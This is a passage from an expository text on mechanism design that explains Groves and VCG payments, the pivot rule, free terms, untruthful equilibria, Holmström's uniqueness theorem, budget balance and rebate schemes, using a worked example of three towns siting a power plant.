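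$$P_i = \sum_j r_j(a) + g_a - \Big(\sum_{j \ne i} r_j(a) + g_a\Big) = r_i(a),$$

so every town simply receives what it reported, and town 1 can gain 14 by padding its figures. The auction in which the winner pays its own bid has the same flaw.

Finally, every weight must be positive. If the authority gives town 1 a weight of −1, harm to town 1 counts as a benefit. The objective for A is then $-10 + 2 + 3 = -5$, the smallest of the four, and the authority builds there. Dividing by −1 turns the utility in step 2 into $H_1 + T(a)$, so the authority has chosen the worst outcome for the town. If town 1 reports 0 for A and 20 for B, the plant goes to B and the town's utility rises from $H_1 - 5$ to $H_1 + 9$. No other payment would make truthful reporting optimal under this rule, because a player choosing from a fixed price list never switches to A when A becomes more costly to it, whereas with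 a negative weight a higher reported cost for A can bring the plant there.

### Ties and zero weights

The proof works however the designer breaks ties. If town 1's cost for site A were 12 instead of 10, the totals for A and B would both be 17, and town 1's utility would be $5 - 17 = -12$ at either site. The other towns would be indifferent too. The authority could choose between the sites at random, alphabetically, or even by a rule that depends on the reports. In other mechanisms a tie can matter to the designer. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* breaks ties in favour of the higher price, which makes no difference to the buyer but brings the seller more money.

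Many definitions of an affine maximiser allow a player to have zero weight. The Groves formula would then divide by zero, and that player's report can matter only when there is a tie. *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* (Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, 2012) gives an example of an affine maximiser with two players, weighted 1 and 0. The rule always picks one of player 1's favourite outcomes and, if there are several, picks the one that player 2 likes least. Player 2 therefore has a reason to lie.

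Suppose town 1 is indifferent between A and B, and the authority breaks the tie by building wherever town 2 reports the higher cost. If town 2's cost is 2 at A and 9 at B, an honest report brings the plant to B. Town 2 will report honestly only if it receives at least 7 more at B than at A. If its costs are reversed, an honest report brings the plant to A, and town 2 must receive at least 7 more at A than at B. No single price list can meet both conditions, so payments cannot make honesty attractive in both cases.

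Carbajal and colleagues repair the definition by restricting how ties are broken. When several outcomes tie under the reports of the players with positive weight, the designer must choose among them with a rule that is truthful for the remaining players. That rule can minimise a second affine function that gives weight to some of those players, with any further ties broken in the same way. In the example, the authority could build at whichever of the two sites costs town 2 less, and pay town 2 nothing. The problem doesn't arise when every player has positive weight.

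### Lies that cost nothing

Honesty is only weakly best because a lie doesn't change the player's payoff if it leads to the same decision as the truth, as *Sequential mechanism design* (2007) notes. If the other towns are honest, town 1 can report any figure below 12 for site A without changing its payment or the chosen site.

The town cannot know this when it reports. Suppose the other towns' costs had come to 0 at A, 6.5 at B and 20 at C. The honest totals would have been 10 for A and 10.5 for B, so a report of 11 for A would have moved the plant to B and left town 1 half a unit worse off. Most lies carry a risk of this kind, but some carry none. If town 1's true cost for a plant at A were 40, it could safely report 50, because importing for 30 beats A in both cases.

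A player can hurt others by misreporting even when its own utility doesn't change. In the bridge example, suppose the contractor whose cost is 55 asks for 41 instead. It still loses and receives nothing, but the winner's payment falls from 55 to 41. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, call a rule *non-bossy* if no player can change the result, payments included, without changing its own utility, so Vickrey's auction is bossy.

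### Equilibria in which players lie

Because honesty is only weakly best, there can be Nash equilibria in which nobody is honest. Suppose all three towns report 31 for every site. The other two towns' figures add up to 62 at each site, so the authority imports whatever town 1 reports. The same is true for towns 2 and 3, so no town can gain by changing its report. The lies that made the scheme without payments fail are therefore an equilibrium here too. Under the pivot rule each town also pays nothing in this equilibrium, so all three are better off than if they had all been honest.

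The definition of truthfulness allows such cases. Nisan's definition of implementing a rule requires only that some equilibrium in dominant strategies produces the right outcome, and he remarks that it allows other equilibria. A town that reports 31 everywhere also takes a risk that an honest town does not. If the other two towns are honest, the lie leaves town 1 with a utility of −25 instead of −10.

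Saijo and colleagues ask when a rule can avoid bad equilibria altogether. They call a rule *securely implementable* if some mechanism gives every player a dominant strategy, and both these strategies and every Nash equilibrium lead to the right outcome. They prove that a rule is securely implementable exactly when it is truthful and has the *rectangular property*. This property applies to any set of reports where no player would be better or worse off by switching to the truth while the others keep their reports. It requires that the outcome would also stay the same if all players switched to the truth together.

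The towns fail this test. When they all report 31, any one of them could report truthfully instead without affecting its utility, because the authority would still import. If they all reported truthfully, the plant would go to A.

Some Groves mechanisms pass the test. Suppose the towns were choosing the size of a shared park, which could be any number of hectares, and each town liked the park less the further its size was from the town's ideal. The size with the highest total value would change whenever a town changed its reported ideal. Every lie would therefore change the size of the park and leave the liar worse off, so honest reports would be the only equilibrium. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to carry out an indivisible public project, Saijo and colleagues find that no securely implementable rule maximises total value.

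Untruthful equilibria also seem to matter in practice. Bochet (2023) describes a 2006 experiment by Timothy Cason and colleagues that compared two mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy, only one of which has bad equilibria. In that mechanism, participants played their dominant strategies barely half the time and got stuck at the bad outcomes. They played their dominant strategies far more often in the other mechanism.

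## What does the free term change?

In the proof of truthfulness, player $i$'s utility is $u_i = H_i(r_{-i}) - T(a)/w_i$, where $T(a)$ is the affine objective computed with player $i$'s true cost. The free term $H_i$ depends only on the other players' reports, so it is the same whatever player $i$ reports and does not affect whether lying would increase player $i$'s utility.

Here is town 1's utility at each outcome under three different free terms, with the other towns honest:

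| Outcome | $H_1 = 0$ | $H_1 = 5$ | $H_1 = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | **−15** | **−10** | **15** |
| Site B | −17 | −12 | 13 |
| Site C | −18 | −13 | 12 |
| Import | −30 | −25 | 0 |

Town 1 prefers A to B by 2 in every column, so it has the same incentive to report truthfully in each. But it would pay 15 to get out of the first arrangement and up to 15 to get into the last.

### Three free terms for the towns

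The authority builds at A in all three cases below. The pivot rule sets each town's free term to the smallest objective the authority could attain if it ignored that town's costs, which gives 5, 8 and 11.

| Free term | Town 1 receives | Town 2 receives | Town 3 receives | Total | Towns' utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5 | −13 | −12 | −30 | −15, −15, −15 |
| Pivot rule | 0 | −5 | −1 | −6 | −10, −7, −4 |
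| 30 for every town | 25 | 17 | 18 | 60 | 15, 15, 15 |

Nisan considers a free term of zero simple but usually senseless, though he has the opposite of the towns' problem in mind. When players benefit from the outcome, it makes the designer pay them a great deal. If a project is worth 10 to each of three people, each receives 20, the sum of the other two's gains.

Under the pivot rule, each town pays the amount by which counting its costs raises the total cost to the other towns. Town 1 pays nothing, because the authority would build at A even if it ignored town 1. If it ignored town 2, it would build at B, where the other two towns bear 8 instead of 13, so town 2 pays 5. If it ignored town 3, it would build at C, where the other two bear 11 instead of 12, so town 3 pays 1.

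With a free term of 30, every town ends up 15 better off than if the authority had imported. Building at A saves the region 15 in total, so each town gains an amount equal to the entire saving. The authority pays 60 for a plant that costs the towns 15, when it could have imported for 30.

When the site is chosen with equal weights, the payments add up to the sum of the free terms minus twice the total cost. If each free term were 10, the payments would be 5, −3 and −2, and no money would enter or leave the region. The payments balance only because the total cost is 15. If it were 17, the towns would pay the authority a net 4.

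### What the pivot rule guarantees

Write $G_i(b) = \sum_{j \ne i} w_j r_j(b) + g_b$ for the objective without player $i$'s part, and let $b_i$ be an outcome where $G_i$ is smallest. The pivot rule sets $H_i = G_i(b_i)/w_i$, so the payment is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{w_i}\big(G_i(b_i) - G_i(a)\big).$$

Since $b_i$ minimises $G_i$, this is never positive, and nobody receives money. Nisan calls this property "no positive transfers".

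For an honest player, subtracting the true cost gives $u_i = \big(G_i(b_i) - T(a)\big)/w_i$. The designer chose $a$ to minimise $T$, so $T(a)$ is at most $T(b_i) = w_i c_i(b_i) + G_i(b_i)$. Substituting this gives

$$u_i \ge -c_i(b_i).$$

If every value is zero or positive, then every cost is zero or negative and the right-hand side is at least zero. An honest player therefore never loses by taking part, a property economists call *individual rationality*.

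*A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) gives an example with three voters and two options. Voter 1 would give $30 to have option A instead of B, and voter 3 would give $40. Voter 2 would give $60 to have B instead of A. Option A wins by 70 to 60. Without voter 1, B would have won by 60 to 40, so voter 1 pays $20. Without voter 3, B would have won by 60 to 30, so voter 3 pays $30. Voter 2 didn't change the result and pays nothing. Voters 1 and 3 each have a net gain of $10.

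Voter 2 has lost nothing by this accounting, because the table of values gives voter 2 zero for A and 60 for B. But if B is the status quo, voter 2 is $60 worse off and receives no compensation. The choice of zero doesn't affect the payments, because adding the same amount to one player's cost at every outcome leaves every pivot payment unchanged. Measured from site A, town 1's costs of 10, 4, 6 and 0 become 0, −6, −4 and −10. Its values are then all zero or positive, so the guarantee applies, but it ensures only that town 1 will do no worse than having the plant at A. Individual rationality is useful to a player only if zero on the scale is what the player would have by staying out.

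Tideman and Tullock describe the pivot rule as giving each voter an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention". If voter $i$ abstains, the others choose $b_i$, and the voter's utility is the bound $-c_i(b_i)$. On this reading, the towns do have a reason to take part. Town 2 ends up at −7, but if it abstained, the plant would go to B and the town would end up at −9. Town 3 ends up at −4 instead of −7, and town 1 at −10 either way.

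The towns would have a stronger position if the authority could not build anywhere without the consent of all three. A town that stayed out would then get imported electricity and a utility of zero, and every town in the pivot row of the table would stay out. Tideman and Tullock give the example of a plan to demolish somebody's home to make room for a neighbourhood park. If the neighbours report a larger gain from the park than the owner's loss, the owner loses the house. Tideman and Tullock point out that majority rule can confiscate property in the same way, and suggest that a constitution could require such proposals to include reasonable compensation.

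They also say that the process itself cannot compensate the losers, because a voter who expected compensation would exaggerate the loss. That is true if compensation rises with the loss a voter reports, as in the reimbursement scheme that fails for the towns. A free term can compensate a player without encouraging exaggeration, because it doesn't depend on that player's own report.

### Paying every town to take part

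If every town can refuse to take part, town 1's free term must be at least 30, given the other towns' reports. Suppose that town 1's cost would be 100 at every site. Honest reports then lead the authority to import, so town 1 bears no cost and receives $H_1 - 30$. It takes part only if $H_1$ is at least 30. A free term of 30 is also enough, whatever the town's costs are. Importing is always an option, so the smallest value of $T$ is never above 30, and the town's utility of $30 - T(a)$ is never negative.

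The argument applies separately to each set of reports from the other towns, so the authority cannot save money by using 30 for some of those sets and less for others. A town with weight $w_i$ needs $30/w_i$, so town 1 would need 15 if the authority counted its costs twice.

*Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) restates a theorem that strengthens this result. If each player's domain is connected (a single piece), as the towns' domains are, then no truthful payments that secure participation, whatever their form, can charge a player more for the efficient outcome than payments with the best free term do. In this example, an authority that wants the cheapest site, honesty as a dominant strategy and the towns to take part willingly must therefore pay at least 60.

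Nisan derives the same free term differently. When outcomes impose costs, he suggests taking the best outcome "when *i* does not participate" and deciding what that means in each application. If one contractor does not participate, a city can hire another, so the free term is the next-lowest bid. Without town 1's consent, the authority can only import.

### Vickrey's suppliers

Vickrey ran into this expense in 1961, before there was a general theory of such payments. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, he considered a market with too few buyers and sellers for competition to work well, and imagined a public agency that buys the whole supply and resells it. The agency needs the true supply and demand curves, but if it sets a single price from the traders' reports, the traders gain by misreporting.

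In Vickrey's scheme, the agency adds up the reported curves, finds the quantity that balances them, and pays each supplier a different amount for each unit. The supplier receives, for each unit, the price the market would have reached if the supplier had stopped at that unit. These prices form a residual curve, which shows what the rest of the market would pay for each further unit from this supplier after using everyone else's supply. The total payment is the area under this curve up to the quantity the supplier delivers.

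A supplier that overstates its costs sells fewer units and loses more in payment than it saves in costs. One that understates them is paid less for the extra units than they cost to make. In the notation used for the towns, the area is a Groves payment with the free term set so that a supplier that delivers nothing is paid nothing. The 30 likewise ensures that a town is paid nothing when the authority imports.

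Each buyer, in turn, pays what its unit costs the rest of the market, and the agency runs a deficit. If a single seller has a cost of 3 and a single buyer values the item at 8, the seller receives 8, because that is what its unit is worth to the rest of the market, and the buyer pays 3. The agency loses 5, which equals the gain from the trade. Vickrey concluded that, since public funds are costly to raise, it was "highly doubtful" that carrying out the scheme in full could ever be justified.

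He also saw that the scheme rewards size. Suppose an agency needs two units, and four suppliers can each make one, at costs of 2, 3, 5 and 9. It buys from the two cheapest and pays each of them 5, the cost of the unit that would replace theirs. If these two suppliers merge, replacing both their units would cost $5 + 9 = 14$, so the merged firm receives 14. Merging raises their income from 10 to 14 without changing what anyone produces.

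The towns face the opposite incentive when each has a free term of 30. Towns 2 and 3 together receive 35. As a single town they would receive $30 - 10 = 20$, and the authority's bill would fall from 60 to 45. The suppliers in Vickrey's market can replace one another, so a merger removes an alternative, whereas every town must consent, so a merger of towns removes a veto.

### Clarke, Groves, and Groves and Loeb

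*Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) addresses the problem of people understating what a public good is worth to them so that others will pay for it. Each person pays a fixed charge, which their own report cannot affect, and a variable charge for the change their report causes. To set the fixed charge, a court or some other body first assigns each person a price per unit, and these prices add up to the cost of a unit. Anyone who reports nothing is treated as valuing each unit at exactly their assigned price.

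Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Ben, share a flood wall that costs 10 per metre of height. Each has an assigned price of 5. At height $q$, a further metre is worth $9 - q$ to Ann and $7 - q$ to Ben. These values add up to 10 at $q = 3$, so they build the wall 3 metres high.

- If Ann had revealed nothing, the wall would be 2 metres high, where $5 + (7 - q) = 10$. Her fixed charge is $5 \times 2 = 10$. For the third metre she pays its cost minus its value to Ben, which comes to 5.5.
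- If Ben had revealed nothing, the wall would be 4 metres high, where $(9 - q) + 5 = 10$. His fixed charge is $5 \times 4 = 20$. Lowering the wall to 3 metres saves its cost minus Ann's value for the last metre, which comes to 4.5, and he gets this back.

Each pays 15.5, so together they pay 31 for a wall that costs 30. Clarke observed that the contributions always cover the cost of supply and usually exceed it. The modern pivot rule is the version that treats a player who reports nothing as having no stake in the decision, rather than an assigned stake.

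In the 1973 paper about a head office and its subunits, Groves subtracted only a constant $A_i$ from each manager's payment. Groves compared it to a "franchise" price that the head office charges a subunit in every period. A constant free term can be zero or 30, as in the towns' example, but it cannot follow the pivot rule, because that rule's free term changes with the other players' reports. Suppose the head office expects the other subunits to earn 20 and sets the franchise price at 18. A manager whose own subunit earns 4 gets 4 + 20 − 18 = 6. Sending false figures that bring the subunit 1 more and cost the others 3 would leave the manager with 5 + 17 − 18 = 4.

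Groves compared this with profit sharing, which also gives managers the right incentives if the head can observe the organisation's total profit. But under profit sharing, a manager earns less whenever a colleague makes a bad decision. The Groves payment instead uses the payoffs the head expects if the other managers make their best decisions, so a manager's income depends on what colleagues report but not on how well they then perform.

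Groves and Loeb (1975) took the step from honesty on average to honesty as a dominant strategy in *Incentives and public inputs*. As d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet describe the model in *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information*, a group of firms all use one input, such as a reservoir, and a central agency chooses how much of it to provide. Each firm reports how much revenue it would earn from each possible quantity. The agency picks the quantity that maximises total reported revenue minus the cost of the input. Each firm then receives the others' reported revenue, minus the full cost of the input, minus a term that the agency chooses.

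Say a reservoir costs 12 and would earn one farm 9 and another 8. If the agency sets the last term to zero, the first farm receives $8 - 12 = -4$ and the second $9 - 12 = -3$. Each farm ends up with 5, the whole net gain, and the agency collects only 7 of the 12 it needs. It can collect more by raising the last term, and honesty stays optimal as long as that term doesn't depend on the farm's own report. Holmström restates the argument with an arbitrary function of the other players' reports as the last term, which is the free term in its present form. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet balance the agency's budget by requiring honesty to be best only on average, given each firm's beliefs about the others.

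Tideman and Tullock were early in seeing these papers as versions of one idea. By their account, Clarke and Groves did not know of each other's work or of Vickrey's. They thought Clarke's papers had made little impression because the idea ran against the intuition of most welfare economists and because Clarke was hard to read. They also estimated that the pivot rule would collect a total of roughly one voter's ordinary tax bill from a large electorate, so if the citizens of the United States voted on the federal budget, they would pay about $2,000 between them in extra charges. Tideman and Plassmann (2016) trace the same line of work and find one principle behind it, that a process is efficient only if everyone involved bears the marginal cost of their own actions.

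### Choosing the free term from a belief

Vickrey doubted that anyone could make the scheme cheaper while keeping reports truthful. Every modification he tried either gave players a reason to misreport again or relied on outside information about the true price. Recent work uses outside information, putting what the designer knows or believes about a player into that player's free term.

The designer can get both the pivot rule's free term and the free term of 30 by replacing player $i$'s costs with default costs, finding the smallest objective, and dividing it by $w_i$. Under the pivot rule the default costs are zero. For a free term of 30 they are so high that no site can win. An honest player's utility is the smallest objective with the default costs minus the smallest objective with the true costs, all divided by $w_i$. It cannot be negative if none of the player's true costs is higher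 than the corresponding default cost.

Suppose the authority knows that no site would cost any town more than 12. It can then use 12 as the default cost of every site:

| | Smallest objective with default costs | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | $12 + 5 = 17$ | 12 | 2 |
| Town 2 | $12 + 8 = 20$ | 7 | 5 |
| Town 3 | $12 + 11 = 23$ | 11 | 8 |

The towns still gain by taking part, and the authority pays 30 instead of 60, no more than importing would have cost. The free terms could not be lower, because a town whose true cost was 12 at every site would then refuse to take part. Prasad and colleagues call this the *weakest-type* mechanism, after the possible player who gains least from taking part. They trace it to Krishna and Perry, who showed in *Efficient Mechanism Design* (1998) that a generalised VCG mechanism brings the planner the most revenue of any efficient mechanism.

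The free term may depend on the other players' reports, so the bound may also depend on them. In one of Prasad and colleagues' examples, an auctioneer doesn't know whether an item's quality is high or low, but knows that all the bids will cluster around one value if it is high and around another if it is low. The auctioneer can then tell from the other bids which range a bidder's value must lie in, and set that bidder's free term accordingly.

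If the authority is wrong about the bound, towns may not want to take part, but they still have no reason to lie. With a bound of 8, town 1's free term would be $8 + 5 = 13$. The town would receive 8 for a plant that costs it 10, so it would rather have refused. But as long as it can still report its true costs, no other report would leave it better off.

The same holds when the designer has a probability distribution, or *prior*, instead of a bound. Csóka (2026), in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, compares several free terms for a project that affects three people. Each person either gains 10 from the project or loses 6, independently and with equal probability. The project goes ahead if the reported total is positive, which requires at least two people to report a gain. Each cell below shows what one person receives after reporting a loss, then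 after reporting a gain.

| The other two report | Zero free term | Pivot rule | Centred | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two losses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |
| One loss, one gain | 0, 4 | −4, 0 | −2, 2 | −4, 0 |
| Two gains | 20, 20 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In every column, the gap between the two payments is 0 in the first row, 4 in the second and 0 in the third. A person deciding what to report needs to consider only these gaps, and the free term cannot change them.

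The last two columns use the prior. The centred rule subtracts the average of what the person would otherwise receive, so the expected payment is zero for any reports by the others. The last rule adjusts this further so that an honest person's expected utility is 3 whatever the others report. For example, when the other two disagree, a person who would lose 6 pays 4 and the project does not go ahead, while a person who would gain 10 pays nothing and the project does. Their utilities are −4 and 10, which average 3. Under the pivot rule, an honest person's expected utility is 0, 3 or 2, depending on which row of the table matches the others' reports.

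Csóka stresses that honesty remains a dominant strategy even if the prior is wrong, and that only the promised expected payoff of 3 depends on the prior. If the real chance of a gain were one in four, the same person would expect $\frac{3}{4} \times (-4) + \frac{1}{4} \times 10 = -0.5$ when the other two disagree.

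## Are there other truthful payments, and can they sum to zero?

All the truthful payments to the towns so far have been Groves payments. If players' costs can vary continuously, there is generally no payment of another form that makes honesty a best reply and leaves no money over.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that Groves payments are the only truthful ones for a designer who picks the cheapest outcome. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, state the theorem with its main assumption, that a player could have any cost function. A designer usually knows more than that. For example, the cost of a reservoir to a farm probably changes smoothly with its size. Ruling out some cost functions might give the designer more truthful payments to choose from, but Walker (1978) found that it adds none if the designer knows only that costs are strictly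 convex, meaning that each further unit costs more than the last.

Holmström extended the result to every convex domain. A domain is convex if any weighted average of two possible cost functions is also possible. The individual cost functions need not be convex. The towns' domains are convex because averaging two lists of non-negative costs gives another such list. So if the authority builds at the cheapest site, every truthful way of paying the towns is a Groves payment with some free term.

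### Holmström's proof

Fix the other players' reports, and let $c$ and $c'$ be any two cost functions that player $i$ could have. For each $y$ from 0 to 1, let the player's true cost be $c_y = (1-y)\,c + y\,c'$. Write $a(y)$ for the outcome the designer picks when the player reports $c_y$, and $U(y)$ for the player's utility if it reports honestly.

Suppose the true cost moves from $c_y$ to $c_{y+\varepsilon}$ but the player still reports $c_y$. The outcome and the payment stay the same, and the player's utility changes only because outcome $a(y)$ now costs it a different amount. Honesty must do at least as well as this, so

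$$U(y+\varepsilon) \;\ge\; U(y) - \varepsilon\,\big[c'(a(y)) - c(a(y))\big].$$

Taking $\varepsilon$ small and positive shows that the slope of $U$ is at least $c(a(y)) - c'(a(y))$, and taking it small and negative shows that the slope is at most the same number. Payments do not appear in this expression, so the slope depends only on which outcome the designer picks.

A rival truthful payment can be written as a Groves payment plus some extra amount $h(y)$, which may depend on the player's own report. The player's utility from reporting honestly has the same slope under both payments, and the two utilities differ by exactly $h(y)$, so the derivative of $h$ is zero.

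A function can have zero slope almost everywhere and still change, for example by jumping. Holmström rules this out by showing that the player's costs at the chosen outcomes change at a limited rate along the path, so neither $U$ nor $h$ can jump. The extra amount is therefore the same for $c$ and $c'$. Since these were any two reports the player could make, the extra amount belongs in the free term. The path need not be straight. Holmström's theorem covers every *smoothly connected* domain, meaning one where a path like this joins any two cost functions without leaving the domain.

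If every town except town 1 reports honestly, the objective is $r_1(A) + 5$ at site A and $r_1(B) + 13$ at site B. When these are the two best outcomes, the authority switches from A to B once A costs town 1 over 8 more than B does. For honesty to be optimal, town 1 must prefer A just below that threshold and B just above it, so the payment at A must be exactly 8 more than the payment at B. The Groves payments, −5 at A and −13 at B, satisfy this.

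This argument needs only a fixed rule for picking the outcome, even one that doesn't pick the cheapest site, so the result also holds with weights and offsets. If the authority counts town 1's costs twice, it switches from A to B once town 1's cost at A exceeds its cost at B by more than 4, so town 1 must receive exactly 4 more at A. Dividing the bracket by the weight also gives 4, so that division is the only correction that works. The argument doesn't show which other rules for picking the outcome can be truthful.

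Brown University's *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* (2020) gives a proof along these lines for any fixed rule and finitely many outcomes. Two outcomes are "close" if almost identical reports can lead to them, and the difference between the payments for close outcomes has only one possible value. If the domain is connected, a chain of close outcomes joins any two outcomes, so the difference between their payments is also fixed.

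### Gaps and kinks

The payments are no longer unique if costs can't vary continuously. Suppose a contractor's cost for a job is either 1 or 3, and the city can get the job done elsewhere for 2. The city should hire the contractor if the cost is 1 and go elsewhere if it is 3. Let $p$ be how much more the contractor receives for doing the job than for not doing it. A contractor whose cost is 1 has no reason to lie if $p$ is at least 1, and one whose cost is 3 has no reason to lie if $p$ is at most 3, so any $p$ from 1 to 3 is truthful. The Groves payment sets $p = 2$, which would be the only truthful value if the cost could lie anywhere from 1 to 3.

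Brown University's notes give a similar example, an auction where every value is a whole number. The winner can pay the second-highest bid plus one half, or plus one third, and truthful bidding is still a best reply, because no bidder's value lies between the second-highest bid and the price.

Kinks can have the same effect when there are infinitely many outcomes. In Holmström's counterexample, two players choose a number between 0 and 1, and player 1's value has a kink at the number the designer picks. In a version with simple numbers, the players choose the size $d$ of a park. Player 1 has an ideal size $x$ and bears a cost of $|d - x|$, while player 2 gains $d/2$. Making the park larger than $x$ costs player 1 more than player 2 gains, and making it smaller hurts both, so the designer always picks $d = x$.

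The Groves payment gives player 1 the other player's gain, $x/2$, plus a free term. Honesty is still best if we add a further $x/4$, even though this extra payment depends on player 1's own report. If player 1 overstates its ideal by 0.1, it receives 0.075 more but bears a cost of 0.1. If it understates, it receives less and also bears a cost. The slope argument fails here because the designer always picks $d = x$, where player 1's cost has no derivative with respect to $x$.

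### The condition for a balanced budget

Uniqueness makes it possible to test whether truthful payments can ever sum to zero. Take equal weights, and let each offset be a real cost to the designer. Let $M$ be the smallest total cost, including the designer's. Adding up the Groves payments and the designer's own cost gives

$$\sum_i P_i + g_a = \sum_i H_i(r_{-i}) - (n-1)\,M.$$

The budget balances if the left side is zero for every possible set of reports, which means that no money enters or leaves the group. This requires

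$$(n-1)\,M = \sum_i H_i(r_{-i}),$$

so $(n-1)M$ must be a sum of functions that each leave out one player's report.

Suppose one of two players must do a chore. The first player's cost lies between 1 and 3, and the second's between 2 and 4. Here $n - 1$ is 1, so the smaller cost would have to be the sum of a function of the first player's cost and a function of the second's. The table shows the smaller cost at the ends of the two ranges.

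| | Player 2's cost is 2 | Player 2's cost is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's cost is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1's cost is 3 | 2 | 3 |

If the minimum were a sum of this kind, raising player 2's cost from 2 to 4 would add the same amount in both rows. It adds 0 in the first row and 1 in the second. The difference between these increases, $(3 - 2) - (1 - 1) = 1$, is the *mixed difference*, which would have to be zero. So if the chore goes to the player with the lower cost, truthful payments cannot always sum to zero. In at least one of the four cells, their sum must differ from zero by at least a quarter.

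The result requires that costs can take any value in the two ranges. If only the four costs in the table were possible, the gaps between them would let the designer use payments that are not Groves payments. For example, whoever does the chore could receive 1.25 from the other player, whatever the two report. Both players would be honest, and the payments would always sum to zero. But this fails if the first player's cost can be 2.8 when the second's is 2.9. The first player should then do the chore, which would leave it with $1.25 - 2.8 = -1.55$. If it claims a cost of 3, the second player does the chore, and the first player loses only the 1.25 it pays.

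For the three towns, the same test uses eight cases, in which each town reports either its true costs or 31 for every site. If all three are honest, $M$ is 15. In the other seven cases the authority imports, and $M$ is 30. Adding the eight figures, with a minus sign whenever an odd number of towns report 31, gives $15 - 3 \times 30 + 3 \times 30 - 30 = -15$. Each $H_i$ would add nothing to such a sum, because it is the same whether or not town $i$ reports 31, and those two cases have opposite signs. The towns therefore can't balance their budget with any truthful payments, however the authority chooses the free terms. Holmström regarded the uniqueness theorem as a negative result for this reason, since knowing more about players' preferences does not usually give the designer any new payments.

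### Costs that do balance

The condition does hold for some kinds of cost. Suppose that three towns share a park of size $d$, and that town $i$ has an ideal size $\theta_i$ and bears a cost of $(d - \theta_i)^2$. The total is smallest when $d$ is the average of the three ideals, and it then equals

$$M = \tfrac{2}{3}\big(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2 + \theta_3^2 - \theta_1\theta_2 - \theta_1\theta_3 - \theta_2\theta_3\big).$$

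Each term contains at most two of the three ideals, so it can go into the free term of a town whose ideal it does not contain. For example, each town's free term can be two thirds of the squared difference between the other two towns' ideals.

If the ideals are 0, 3 and 6, the park's size is 3 and the towns' costs are 9, 0 and 9. The free terms are 6, 24 and 6. Town 1 receives $6 - 9 = -3$, town 2 receives $24 - 18 = 6$, and town 3 receives $6 - 9 = -3$, so towns 1 and 3 each pay 3 to town 2.

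The method works for any larger number of towns, because a product of two ideals always omits at least one town's ideal. With two towns, $M$ is $(\theta_1 - \theta_2)^2/2$, which contains the product of both ideals, so the budget can't balance. The designer must also know how steeply each town's costs rise. If a town's cost is $b_i(d - \theta_i)^2$ and $b_i$ is private too, $M$ contains a fraction with the sum of all the $b_i$ in the denominator, so it can't be written as a sum of terms that each omit a town.

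### Returning part of the surplus

When the budget can't balance exactly, the designer can still try to return most of the money. Cavallo's *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* starts from the pivot rule, which leaves a surplus when players benefit from the outcome. Suppose four housemates own a car together and value using it on Friday night at 10, 8, 5 and 4. The first gets the car and pays 8, but there is no seller to keep the money.

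Cavallo's method gives each player $1/n$ of the smallest surplus that could have arisen, given the other players' reports. For a single item, this is the second-highest value among the others. The first two housemates receive $5/4 = 1.25$ each and the other two receive $8/4 = 2$ each, returning 6.5 of the 8 to the household. Truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy because nobody's rebate depends on their own report. There is never a deficit because no rebate is larger than a quarter of the actual surplus. The money left over is $2/n$ times the gap between the second- and third-highest values, and it approaches zero as the number of players grows.

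The three towns would get nothing back. Town 1 could have reported a cost of zero for site A, which the other two would choose together, and very high costs for the rest. A would then be chosen whichever town was left out, so nobody would pay anything under the pivot rule. The smallest surplus that town 1's report could produce is therefore zero, and the same is true for towns 2 and 3. Cavallo proves that players never get anything back when their values are unrestricted, provided that nobody may lose by taking part and the designer may never run a deficit. Rebates work for the car because each housemate cares only about using it, so no housemate's report can remove the competition among the others.

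Cavallo also claimed, incorrectly, that no other mechanism with these properties that treats all players alike ever returns more. *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus* (Moulin, 2007) looks for the rebates that lose the smallest share of the group's total value in the worst case. For four players and one item, each player receives two sevenths of the second-highest value among the others, minus one seventh of the third-highest. If the housemates' values were 10, 10, 0 and 0, these rebates would leave 4.3 undistributed, compared with 5 under Cavallo's. With the original values of 10, 8, 5 and 4, Cavallo's rebates do better, leaving 1.5 instead of 3.

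The next table shows the largest share of the group's gain that can go to waste. The gain is the winner's value for an item, or the total cost that the other players avoid when the player with the lowest cost does a chore. The last two columns use Moulin's formulas, $(n-1)/(2^{n-1}-1)$ and $(n-1)/(n2^{n-2}-1)$.

| Players | One item, Cavallo | One item, Moulin | One chore, Moulin |
|---|---|---|---|
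| 3 | 67% | 67% | 40% |
| 4 | 50% | 43% | 20% |
| 5 | 40% | 27% | 10% |
| 7 | 29% | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |

Moulin's formulas cover chores because assigning a chore to one of $n$ players is equivalent to giving exemptions to the other $n-1$, and an exemption is worth to a player what the chore would cost that player. With two players there is one exemption. The pivot rule can then waste the entire gain, and no rebate improves on this worst case.

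The rebates that give the small losses in the last column can leave a player worse off than if it did the chore unpaid. With three players, the best rebate is three fifths of the lower of the other two costs minus one fifth of the higher. If the costs are 5, 0 and 0, each player with a cost of zero gets a rebate of −1, so it must pay 1 although the chore would cost it nothing. If no player may be left worse off in this way, no truthful mechanism that picks the cheapest player does better than the pivot rule in the worst case. Moulin (2009), in *Almost budget-balanced VCG mechanisms to assign multiple objects*, reports that the best mechanism is voluntary for a single item but not for two or more.

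Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, studied the same problem independently. They found optimal rebates for identical items when each further item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. They proved that without that condition, the pivot rule with no rebates is the best in the worst case.

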